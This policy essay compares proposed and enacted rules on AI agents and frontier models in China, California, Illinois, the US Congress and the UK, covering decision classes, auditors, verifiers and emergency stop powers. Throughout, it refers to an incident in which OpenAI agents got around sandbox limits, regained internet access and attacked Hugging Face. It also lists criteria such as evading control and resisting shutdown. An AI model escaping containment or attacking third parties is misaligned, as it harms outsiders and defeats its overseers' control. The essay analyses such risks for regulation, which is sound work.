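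The advisers' statement is not binding, and it relies heavily on human oversight, which can mean very little in practice. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a comment by a small American institute, describes a hypothetical housing office clerk who has 40 minutes to review a computer's ranking of 200 applicants and may change any placement. The clerk has 12 seconds per applicant and can't see what the ranking left out. A rule requiring oversight of autonomous systems would have to specify how much time and information the overseer gets.

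### China's three classes of decision

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration), its economic planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission) and its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a policy that explicitly covers AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) translates in full both the policy and the internet regulator's accompanying questions and answers.

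The sixth of its 38 items calls for clear boundaries between three classes of decision:

- decisions that only the user may make;
- decisions that the agent may make if the user has authorised it;
- decisions that the agent may make on its own.

The policy does not assign any decision to any class, so it leaves open whether an agent may place an order, delete files or pay a bill without asking. Geopolitechs expects such product features to become regulatory questions, but for now companies have to guess. An agent that pays invoices could plausibly fall into any of the three classes, depending on the sum and the payee.

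Two general rules apply to every class. An agent must not exceed what the user has authorised, and the user keeps the right to know about the agent's autonomous decisions and the final say over them. It is unclear how the final say would work for a decision the agent has already carried out. A user may be able to cancel a restaurant booking, but if the agent has wired money abroad or deleted the only copy of a file, the final say is of little use unless the user had a chance to object beforehand. A strict reading would therefore move every irreversible action out of the third class. The EU advisers' concern about reversibility supports a similar conclusion.

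The classes also protect users better than they protect third parties. In the July incidents, the people harmed or targeted were outsiders, and a user can authorise an agent to do something that injures a third party. The policy covers this partly by subjecting all three classes to existing law and social morality, and partly by calling for built-in rules and records that let people trace what an agent did.

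The policy separately divides agents by sector. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the cyberspace authorities and the relevant industry regulator are to decide where companies may use agents, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, the policy relies on company self-assessment, the platforms that distribute agents, and industry self-regulation. This resembles the EU's division by purpose, and an office agent that makes payments could again receive the more lenient treatment.

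According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think American fears about agents are exaggerated because people can always impose hard constraints such as computing quotas, credit ceilings, access permissions and a shutdown mechanism. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI's agents got around theirs in July. Chinese officials seem to have noticed the incident. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reported that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance over models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems.

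### Who writes the Chinese standards, and which ones bind

Xinhua, China's official news agency, describes the May policy as "implementation guidelines" in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The policy directs government departments and encourages companies, and it sets no fines. In the bilingual version published by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, one item under the heading of technological foundations calls for work on tools that would improve the ability to detect and block improper behaviour. A company that ignored this item would not obviously have broken any rule. Some coverage makes the policy sound stricter. Outlook India, for example, writes that the rules require developers to get better at detecting and blocking such behaviour.

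On 27 June, the Standardization Administration of China ordered a mandatory national standard on basic security requirements for agent applications. The order, *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), also covers 28 other standards, most of them for products such as farm machinery and woodworking tools. It allows 18 months for the agent standard, so the text is due around the end of December 2027. The standard will be binding, because Chinese law forbids companies to sell products or services that fail a mandatory standard.

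The Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission oversees the agent standard and has delegated the technical work to the national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260. The order names the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, and the national centre that responds to computer emergencies as the drafting organisations. Brian Tse of the consultancy Concordia AI told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. The agent standard is the only one of the 29 for which the order requires an English version, which suggests that China wants foreigners to read it.

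Most of the other documents on agents are voluntary or still in draft:

- TC260 issued security guidelines on 1 July for organisations that deploy or use agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026).
- In late July it sought comments on a draft standard for how agents deal with each other and with external tools. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) describes its safeguards as recommendations.
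- On 4 November, a state research academy and companies including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba published a self-regulation pact. They promised risk assessments, monitoring and a way to cut off an agent that behaves abnormally, as Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) reported.

The companies' pact gives users final control only over "important matters", while the May policy gives them the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions generally. The pact is more practical, since users don't want to confirm every click, but it lets the companies decide what counts as important.

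China has gone further than California or the EU towards a system for identifying AI agents. The May policy proposes registration platforms that would record an agent's digital identity, developer and compliance certificates. Eight national guidance documents already cover identity codes, identity management and how agents find and call on one another. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Electronics Standardization Institute led the drafting with more than 30 organisations, including Huawei and Tsinghua University. But registration identifies only agents whose operators follow the rules, so it would not have helped Hugging Face much.

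Rules on agents' authority are less developed. In its plan for 2026 to 2030, China promises specific rules for agents and standards for identifying them, but the plan does not yet establish how an agent would prove that it may act for someone, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* (2026). The plan also sets a target of raising the adoption of agents and other new smart devices from 40% in 2025 to more than 90% by 2030. The authorities that are supposed to restrain agents are therefore also responsible for spreading them, and may be reluctant to slow the industry down even if it has not captured them.

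### Whether statutory lists age too quickly

The EU's experience gives critics of statutory lists some good evidence. The Commission did not foresee general-purpose models when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so legislators had to add separate rules for them late in the negotiations. Agents became common after the Act was finished, and none of the eight original bans in Article 5 covers an agent that breaks into another company's computers while solving a puzzle. Ordinary criminal law covers hacking, but it usually requires intent, which is hard to show when the agent chose to break in without being told to.

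Still, where Article 5 has become outdated, it is mostly because of what it leaves out. The ban on live face recognition depends on who is identifying whom, where and for what purpose, so it applies to new software as well as old. Limits based on a technical measure become outdated faster. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is an example, because developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of computing. The Act allows for this difference by letting the Commission change the threshold by itself, while changing the bans takes new legislation.

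Handing the work to experts doesn't always make it faster. European standards bodies have been writing the technical standards that would turn the Act's high-risk requirements into tests. Nannini and colleagues report that this work was late enough to need exceptional measures, with a target of the end of 2026, and that important research on attacks against agents came out after the cybersecurity standard was drafted. China's mandatory standard will take a year and a half if it is on time. OpenAI's agents went from regaining internet access to attacking Hugging Face in three days. No committee can write rules that quickly, so any body that sets limits in advance has to choose ones that will still work when the details change.

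There is also a reason to accept some delay when a limit depends on values as well as evidence. During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted a complete ban on live face recognition by police, while national governments wanted exceptions. Better data on error rates would have informed that argument but could not have settled it, because the two sides disagreed about how much surveillance people should have to accept in return for catching more criminals. Experts have no special claim to decide that for everyone else. When politicians decide it, the public can at least read the exceptions they agreed on, and voters can remove the politicians who got it wrong.

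This reply is weaker where the authorities do not answer to voters. Under the Chinese policy, agents should comply with "mainstream societal values", and the policy lists guiding public opinion among the uses to develop. The tools that stop an agent from overspending can also stop it from helping someone with a request the government dislikes. According to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster work on a fuller AI law. Until that law exists, the mandatory standard is the most likely place to specify which decisions belong in each of the three classes. A cybersecurity committee is well placed to specify how an agent should check that a user has authorised a payment, but it is much less clear that the committee should choose which decisions people must keep for themselves.

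## Independent verifiers under California's SB 813

California's newest AI law, SB 813, relies on private expert bodies, whereas those in the EU and China belong to governments or advise them. The law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, lets the state designate private organisations with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and nothing in the law stops them from releasing a model that their IVO considers dangerous.

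The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But the state has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating verifiers, so the first ones may be more than a year away.

### From application to withdrawal

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text. It puts the Government Operations Agency, the part of the state government that includes the Department of Technology, in charge of the verifiers. The process should work like this:

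1. The agency publishes its application requirements and its criteria for designation.
2. A company, university or nonprofit applies. It describes its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use.
3. The agency considers whether the applicant can assess the risks of a system in operation, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it will assess. If satisfied, it designates the applicant as an IVO.
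4. A developer or deployer hires the IVO. The law prescribes no particular test, so the scope will presumably depend on their contract.
5. Once a year, the IVO sends the agency and the legislature a summary of its methods and any relevant changes in its governance or funding. The summary doesn't have to include what the IVO found.
6. The agency can suspend or end the designation. It must have procedures that consider false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, failure to follow appropriate standards, and any conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence.

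The law also defines a narrower kind of work, the "covered AI audit", which examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. For the largest developers, the most relevant state law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which requires them to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a developer that violates the Act (Governor of California, 2025).

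If a developer's framework promises that agents in cybersecurity tests will have no internet access, an auditor could inspect the network settings, look for past violations and find out who can grant exceptions. Without that promise, the auditor might not mention internet access at all. An independent verification organization (IVO) assessing risk more broadly could raise the issue, but only if the developer had hired it to do that assessment.

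In return, the developer gets a modest benefit in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant to the case but does not decide it. The audit could also hurt the developer, because a report that lists unrepaired weaknesses could help a plaintiff who obtains it.

### The commission that disappeared

No public commission sets the standards. Earlier drafts of SB 813 would have created one, and the bill changed so often that older descriptions of it are unreliable. (It started out as a proposal on how long occupational therapists must keep their records.)

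In the 2025 drafts, the attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have certified AI models and applications as safe, and could have withdrawn the certificates. Under an early draft, a certificate would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The law firm Pillsbury described certification under that draft as a possible "strategic asset that delivers legal protection". A later draft reduced the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. This exchange of certification for legal protection resembled Scherer's proposal, but little of it remains in the signed law.

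By January 2026, a new AI Standards and Safety Commission had replaced the attorney general in the draft. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names the nonprofit Fathom as the source of the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses the June version, in which the commission would have had seven members serving four-year terms:

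- one person from an AI business with more than 100 workers, and one from a business with fewer;
- an academic who studies AI safety;
- a representative of civil society;
- a representative of workers;
- the president of the state accountancy board, or a delegate;
- the attorney general, or a delegate.

The commission would have written two levels of standards, one for complying with state law and one for systems that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for fields as different as healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. This is a serious problem for any general AI commission, although the draft provided for specialist working groups.

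Legislators removed the commission and the state-written standards on 24 August, a change that the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, welcomed the next day. The agency must still convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups help identify existing standards and develop the criteria for verifiers, but they have no fixed membership or terms. The permanent institution is therefore a general administrative agency, and the experts are occasional advisers or employees of private firms.

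Removing the commission also left it unclear who decides that a standard counts as "identified". The Business Software Alliance points out that the law does not specify this, even though courts must treat an audit under such a standard as relevant. It also worries that companies will feel obliged to get audits in case somebody sues them. According to MLex (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law, although OpenAI is a member of the association.

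### A register of auditors

The companion law, AB 1405, applies to anyone who sells covered AI audits, whether or not they are IVOs. The Government Operations Agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer or conduct these audits (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

To join the register, an auditor pays a fee, lists its certifications and the laws it audits under, and submits a description of its procedures. It doesn't have to pass an examination or prove that its methods work. The register is therefore closer to a business directory than to a professional licence, whereas designation as an IVO is supposed to show expertise.

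The rules on conduct are more demanding. An auditor must not check its own work or have a business relationship that would likely impair its objectivity. Its report must describe each deficiency and, where appropriate, a remedy. The report must also disclose anything within the audit's scope that the auditor could not examine, which would help readers distinguish a thorough audit from a superficial one. But the auditor gives the report only to the company that ordered it, and neither California law requires anyone to publish it.

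Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which may investigate. It can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general, but it must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The law treats accountants who follow their profession's existing rules as meeting its requirements on independence and the content of reports. When the agency finds that an accounting firm has broken the law, the state accountancy board investigates.

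### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Unlike California's SB 813, Illinois's SB 315 requires audits without first setting up a system to approve auditors. The bill passed 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. It is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

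From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each developer it covers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance. The act gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

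| | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | No | Yes, every year for large frontier developers |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | The developer |
| Does the state approve auditors? | It will designate IVOs and register auditors | No, though auditors must have demonstrated competence |
| Who receives the report? | The company | The developer, which must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days |
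| What can follow from a bad report? | Nothing under these two laws | The attorney general can sue over the violation |

Illinois has the stronger system for the few companies it covers. A developer there cannot decline an audit, and outsiders will learn the main findings. The penalties are small, though. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and $3 million is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

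People in the two states also disagree about whether enough auditors exist. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, said small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work, according to the local station Rewind 93.5. In opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". Both could be right, since an accounting firm may know how to test a company's controls without knowing how an AI agent might bypass them.

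California legislators dropped compulsory audits from several earlier AI bills, including the 2025 law on frontier models, and now want to establish the auditing profession first. The Business Software Alliance thinks this is backwards because the state is designating verifiers before deciding which uses of AI need verification. That is a fair complaint, but the state could never start if it had to wait for auditors before requiring audits and had to require audits before approving auditors.

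### Competition among verifiers

Private verifiers can match industry salaries, which Scherer feared a regulator could not, and hire without civil service procedures. They can also specialise. One might test whether models help people make biological weapons, while another studies agents that work on computer networks. This partly answers the Chamber of Commerce's objection, because no single group would have to know everything.

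Private firms can also compete on method. If models learn to recognise one firm's tests, a rival can sell a better test without waiting for an official standard to change. Omidyar Network supported the June draft and praised its "market-based" approach, in which the state would choose the outcomes and accredited experts would check whether AI systems achieved them. But the August amendments removed the state's role in choosing outcomes. Verifiers can now compete without a common target, which makes it harder to tell whether a new method is better or just easier to pass.

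Developers may prefer lenient verifiers, because a strict verifier's report could embarrass them or help someone sue them. Each developer chooses and pays its verifier and decides whether to hire it again the next year, so a strict verifier may lose the contract. Verifiers would then have a reason to compete on leniency.

A developer could find a verifier that misses a serious fault even if every verifier is honest. Suppose five firms examine the same developer, and each has a 20% chance of missing a certain serious fault. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A developer that could get a preliminary opinion from all five would often find one that saw no problem. In practice, firms will miss some of the same faults, and developers won't want to open their systems to five of them. But over several years a developer could learn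 which firms tend to find less.

SB 813 allows an independent verification organization (IVO) to charge market rates but not to accept payment that depends on its conclusions. Illinois has the same rule and also forbids the auditor and the developer to hold a financial interest in each other. These rules stop a developer from paying a bonus for a favorable result, but the developer can still hire a different verifier the next year after an unfavorable one.

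Besides its rules on fees, AB 1405 bars anyone who recently held a relevant post at a company from auditing it for 12 months. It also bars auditors from negotiating for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards. The signed version lets an auditor apply the day after finishing, and one who hopes to do so may be lenient with the company.

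The agency's power to end a designation could deter the worst verifiers. But the agency can use it against a lenient verifier only if it knows the verifier missed something, and it doesn't routinely see the reports. The verifier's staff may tell it, because AB 1405 forbids auditors to silence or punish employees who report misconduct. Auditors must also keep their evidence for ten years, so investigators could examine an old audit after an accident. The prospect of that review might make a verifier more careful, but the review itself would come too late to prevent the accident.

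Neither state requires developers to change auditors after a set number of years, and neither has officials repeat a sample of audits to check the results. California's agency could add stricter independence rules without new legislation, but they might not bind accounting firms, because the law already treats a firm that follows its own profession's rules as independent enough. A more thorough solution would be to stop developers from paying their auditors directly. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that governments fund evaluators or arrange a common pool of money for them. If the government also assigned the evaluators, developers would no longer choose their own.

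### Checking promises

SB 813 does not limit what AI systems do. An audit of a frontier developer's compliance mostly checks whether the company keeps its own promises. An independent verification organization (IVO) can also assess a system's risks, but it has no power to stop or restrict the system. The 2025 drafts were closer to a permit system because a verifier could have withdrawn a model's certificate, but certification was still optional.

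Illinois also largely lets developers decide what their frameworks promise. A framework must cover certain subjects, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight, but it doesn't have to set any particular limit on what the model may do. A developer can change its limits if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law covers only risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or damage above $1 billion, so if a company let an agent pay invoices without approval, an auditor would have no reason to report it.

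From 2027, Illinois will also bar large developers from developing or operating frontier models in the state without a current disclosure statement. The requirement resembles a permit, except that a developer meets it by supplying information and paying a fee, and nobody decides whether the model is safe.

Still, a promise is worth more if someone checks that it is kept. Before the Hugging Face break-in, a competent auditor might have asked OpenAI's on-call staff which behaviours they had to report to their superiors, and found that they didn't know. A yearly audit would not have helped during the break-in itself, and embedded evaluators are better placed to notice such problems early.

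Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex that California's laws build the infrastructure for future audit requirements. A later law could require developers to have a model verified before releasing it, and the state would already have verifiers to do the work. OpenAI would prefer that Congress set the requirements. A bill introduced there in July would require audits nationally and override many state rules.

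## Proposed national agencies in the United States and the United Kingdom

That bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also let a federal official order a developer to stop using a dangerous model, a power that neither SB 813 nor the Illinois act provides. A rival proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require a new federal department to approve advanced AI systems before anyone can release them. Another, from Anthropic, would require US officials to persuade a judge before they can halt a model. In the United Kingdom, a parliamentary committee has called for a new regulator to protect people's rights where organisations use AI. None of the four proposals had become law by the start of December 2026.

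| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Anthropic's draft bill | UK committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone working on a system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The largest developers | Companies and public bodies that make or use AI |
| What triggers action | Developing or releasing such a system | An imminent risk of catastrophe | A near-term risk of catastrophe | A threat to human rights |
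| Who decides | The head of a new department | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A new regulator |
| What they can order | Refuse approval; disconnect, modify or disable a system | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Halt a model's release or use | Penalties, with outright bans on the most dangerous uses |
| Who can overrule them | Presumably the courts, under general law | A federal court, but only after a final order | Presumably a higher court | Not yet specified |

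### A department that approves models before release

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September, as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day, as H.R. 10538. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the House bill generally covers AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The EU uses almost the same figure to identify models with systemic risk, but it lets developers above its threshold keep training and releasing models while they work on the risks, whereas the American bill would begin by pausing development.

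The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, while the pause would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train or modify a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Afterwards, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and separate approval for each model before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative.

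A system that needs approval before deployment stays off the market until the regulator acts, whereas one that the regulator can only stop keeps running in the meantime. Requiring approval therefore gives the company a strong reason to produce evidence quickly. Scherer thought such approval might be necessary if AI posed a catastrophic risk. But it would not by itself have covered the research prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it, so the authorisation to develop would matter more in that case.

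*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, proposes an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board to give the department independent scientific and technical advice, but the department's head, a member of the president's cabinet, would make the decisions. One politician could therefore determine which companies may build advanced AI. The sponsors' summary does not mention a special route of appeal, though a company could presumably sue the department, as it can sue most federal agencies.

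The sponsors' case for a compulsory pause rests partly on the companies' own promises. In early September, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office pointed out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and claimed that none had taken meaningful steps to follow through. This was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some of its training in August and did so again later in September. But OpenAI decided for itself when to restart, so the sponsors' point that the public cannot rely on voluntary pledges mostly holds.

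The pause has no end date. California has given itself until 2028 to write rules for a few private verifiers, and a new cabinet department with power over a whole industry could easily take longer. A president who disliked the department might leave its posts empty, which would keep the industry shut down. The sponsors could reply that companies would lobby to get the department running quickly, whereas under a weaker bill they would benefit from delay.

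A strict pause could also make some systems less safe. If the pause bars all changes to covered systems, a developer that finds a fault in a released model might not be allowed to retrain it. An exception for repairs would help, but it would give companies a reason to describe ordinary improvements as repairs.

The scope of the permanent ban is also unclear. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It also includes systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Some people would say that current models already meet the first part of this definition. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists further criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research, to access secured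 systems without authorisation and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. If meeting any one of these criteria were enough, OpenAI's agents would have qualified in July.

This vagueness matters because the penalties are severe. Individuals who recklessly break some of the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. The sponsors also want a "corporate death penalty". Engineers would want to know in advance whether a new model was legal, but at present only the department seems able to tell them.

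The threshold for the pause is much clearer, but it would need regular adjustment. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, developers could build an equally capable model with one eighth of the operations after three years. A threshold meant to catch the same abilities would then have to fall from 10²⁵ operations to 1.25 × 10²⁴. The House bill has the department's head adjust the threshold every year.

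### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a narrower bill. Crowell & Moring date the bill to June, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, as H.R. 9925. The June date probably comes from an earlier discussion draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act. According to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, the sponsors turned that draft's core provisions on frontier models into a bill in about seven weeks.

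The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three groups, each with the duties of the group before it and some more:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that it does.
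- A very large frontier developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain a licensed IVO to assess its safety measures on a continuing basis.

A company moves into a higher group only if it meets both financial thresholds. One that had spent $20 billion on development but earned only $4 billion would not need an IVO, however capable its models were. Officials could not easily correct this, because the bill lets them raise the thresholds but not lower them. The same restriction applies to the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. As training methods improve, dangerous models could take fewer operations than that to train, and only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

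A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the IVOs. The Secretary of Commerce would have the power to stop a model, and would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The bill also provides for expert panels, which would advise only on granting and revoking IVO licences.

The Secretary may act when a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving someone help with a weapon, such as a biological or cyber weapon; by committing a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. An agent that stole $2 million from each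 of 1,000 firms in unrelated attacks would do $2 billion of damage without any single incident reaching the threshold.

An emergency order can suspend all work on a model or impose narrower limits. The Secretary could restrict a model for certain users or purposes, or until the developer had installed a particular safeguard. For example, an order could allow OpenAI to keep testing a model as long as the model had no route to the internet. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer could not avoid it by renaming the model.

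The timing is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose the Secretary serves an order on 1 March:

1. The first order is provisional and needs only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but can skip this if the danger is too close.
2. The company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so by 10 April at the latest, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
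3. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, after 45 days, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order and a written finding.
4. A final order issued that day would last 90 days, until 14 July. The Secretary could renew it, but only with a new finding based on the facts at the time.
5. Once there is a final order, the company can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the court decides otherwise.

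A company might therefore have to stop for up to 45 days before a court could examine the evidence, although it could bring a constitutional claim sooner. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses, would conduct the hearing on the Secretary's own order. The court could later overturn a final order only if the order was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, which is a fairly deferential test.

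That gives a political appointee great power over a few companies. A Secretary could use it against a developer that had criticised the president, or spare one that had supported him. To make misuse visible and temporary, the bill requires the Secretary to send each order to Congress within three days, publish final orders with their reasons, and withdraw an order once its stated conditions are met. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A month and a half is still a long time in this industry, but OpenAI paused some of its work for two weeks in August without obvious lasting damage.

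The power would be more useful after an incident than during one. An IVO that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. In July, OpenAI's agents regained internet access only three days before they attacked Hugging Face, so an IVO could have met its deadline and still been too late. A smaller frontier developer would have no IVO, and the Secretary would depend largely on what the company reported. But an order must state the conditions for lifting it, so after a serious incident the Secretary could decide what the developer had to fix before restarting. OpenAI made that decision for itself last summer. An order could also cover internal use, including the use of research prototypes.

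### Evaluators, corrections and Trahan's revisions

The IVOs under the FRONTIER Act would have a harder job than California's because they would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large both are. On a simple reading, a model worth $50 billion to the public would pass despite a 5% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, since the expected loss is $25 billion. Many people would reject that trade, especially if they bore the risk while others got most of the benefit.

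The developer would choose its IVO, which raises the same worry about lenient verifiers as SB 813. The federal bill has a stronger remedy, requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO could therefore protect itself by reporting weaknesses. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct, so losing its licence would be the main penalty it faced.

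Except in emergencies, the July text relies heavily on recommendations. An IVO recommends corrective actions, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO then has a week to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The Under Secretary receives a report and can demand another assessment. The bill leaves the question of when corrective action becomes mandatory to later rules. A developer with a serious weakness but no imminent catastrophe might therefore receive repeated critical reports without being required to fix the problem.

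Trahan's revisions of 19 November address some of this with an Office of AI Security, evaluators assigned to developers, and corrective orders. Corrective orders would be valuable because they would let officials require a repair before a risk became imminent. California's DMV acquired a similar power in April. Assigning evaluators would prevent developers from picking lenient ones, although whoever assigns them would need protection from lobbying. The drawback is that officials would have more discretion. A wrong order to change how a model works could delay a company by months, so the developer would need a quick way to contest it.

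Trahan's version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to a *Politico* report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

### Federal override of state law

Under the US Constitution, Congress can override state laws, which American lawyers call preemption. The states wrote the first American rules on frontier models, so a federal bill could weaken existing protections as well as create new ones. Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override between June and July, and Trahan alone has since proposed narrowing it further:

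- The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but only for three years, as Roll Call (2026) reported. It would have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.
- The July bill overrides fewer laws but has no expiry date. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk in three areas: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.
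- Trahan's November version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's 2025 law on frontier models, New York's RAISE Act and the new Illinois act as the main state laws the July bill would override. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and decide what their own agencies buy. SB 813 might survive too, because it doesn't oblige developers to do anything.

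Developers have a reasonable argument for a single set of rules. Three states could require three audits of the same model, each with a different definition of risk, and the extra work might not make anyone safer. The federal rules are also stricter in some ways. A violation of the Illinois act costs at most $3 million, while the July bill sets a maximum of $1 million a day, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million.

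But strict federal rules help little if the Department of Commerce doesn't enforce them, and the July bill would prevent states from writing their own. It partly makes up for this by letting state attorneys general sign up to receive reports on developers and sue those that break the federal rules, though they could not issue an emergency order if the Secretary refused to. Trahan's November approach, a federal minimum that states may exceed, protects against a weak federal regulator but gives up most of the uniformity that companies want.

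Nat Purser of AVERI, a policy group that works on AI auditing, had worried about the June draft but called the July version of the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Purser cited the narrower override and the strong auditing provisions as reasons for confidence but still wanted improvements to the text.

### Anthropic's draft and the federal judge

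Anthropic has privately shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the draft differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in who can order a model stopped. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC to stop a model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

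The judge could halt a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. These thresholds are almost the same as those in the FRONTIER Act. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

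The company thresholds come from a framework that Anthropic published in June. It would cover developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. Because meeting either threshold is enough, a well-funded laboratory with no customers would be covered, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would not have the duties of the two higher groups.

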